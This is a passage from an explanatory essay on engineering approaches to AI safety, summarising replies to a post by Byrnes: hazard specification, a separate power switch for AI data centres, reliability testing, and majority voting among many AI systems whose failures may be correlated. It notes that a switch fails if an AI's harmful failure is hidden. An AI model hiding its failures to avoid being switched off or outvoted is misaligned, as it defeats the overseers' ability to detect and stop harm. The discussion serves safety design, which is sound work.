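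Another reply draws on Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them. Anton Troynikov similarly proposes controlling things that engineers can measure, such as the computing power and electricity an AI uses, and building a disconnected switch that cuts power to its data centre. Like the separately specified guards on aircraft, the switch has its own requirements, and it is much simpler than the AI. This approach avoids having to predict everything the AI will do, but someone still has to recognise when to use the switch, and they would have no reason to use it if the failure were hidden.

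Some readers of Byrnes's post defended more limited goals. One suggested making a single response from a language model 99.99% reliable against certain attacks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, where the test result is of little use. Another reader pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their models and extend them as the models improve. This is good evidence that specifications are useful for present systems, but weaker evidence about systems that act for years in untested situations.

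A reader who had worked on reliable computer networks gave the reply closest to design diversity. The reader suggested that if 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre are aligned, or all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time, engineers could try to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. A majority vote will almost always overrule 1 harmful system in 1,000 if the rest are sound, but if 1,000 copies of one model all become harmful on the same 0.1% of occasions, the majority will be harmful on those occasions too.

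Without a vote, independent systems become riskier than identical copies if any one system can do irreversible damage alone. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 identical copies.
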